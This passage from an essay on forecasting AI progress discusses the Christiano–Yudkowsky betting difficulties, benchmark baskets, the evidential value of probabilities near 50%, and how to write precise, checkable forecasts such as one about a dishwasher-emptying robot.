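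Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding anything to bet on. In a conversation with Cotra, Yudkowsky said that each thought his own view fit the present, so both would forecast the near future by extending the same trends. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise faster than their trends within two or three years. The three never agreed on a basket, partly because Yudkowsky expects benchmark trends to continue and trusts people's sense of how intelligent a model is more than its scores.

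A basket of questions is a good idea because one question settles little. It also helps to choose questions with probabilities near 50%. If one forecaster says 30% and the other says 70%, either outcome favours one of them by a factor of 2.3. Five independent results like this in the same forecaster's favour give a factor of almost 70. The Olympiad question could produce a factor of two only if the unlikely outcome happened.

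Forecasters should define the deadline as carefully as the event. Manifold quotes Christiano's complaint that the "largest point of confusion" about the Olympiad was whether an AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or by the end of the year. Forecasters should also specify how much human help is allowed. *Hurtling through 2026* includes a forecast about AI making a game from a one-paragraph request. Two AI models judged that this had probably come true, citing games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely the work of AI. The essay says that people probably put more work into most of those games than a single request. Asking models for a verdict takes little effort, but they may be poor judges of what models can do.

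A usable forecast for the dishwasher robot might be "By the end of 2030, a company sells the public a robot that costs at most $30,000 and empties the dishwasher in 18 of 20 kitchens it has never seen, in under 20 minutes each, without a remote operator and without breaking anything." An independent tester could check whether this had happened in a month.

A forecaster can also ask directly which of two advances will come first, such as whether this robot will go on sale before an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis. The answer is known as soon as either happens, and it doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, as long as one of the two happens before then. In 2016 most researchers would probably have expected the robot to come first.
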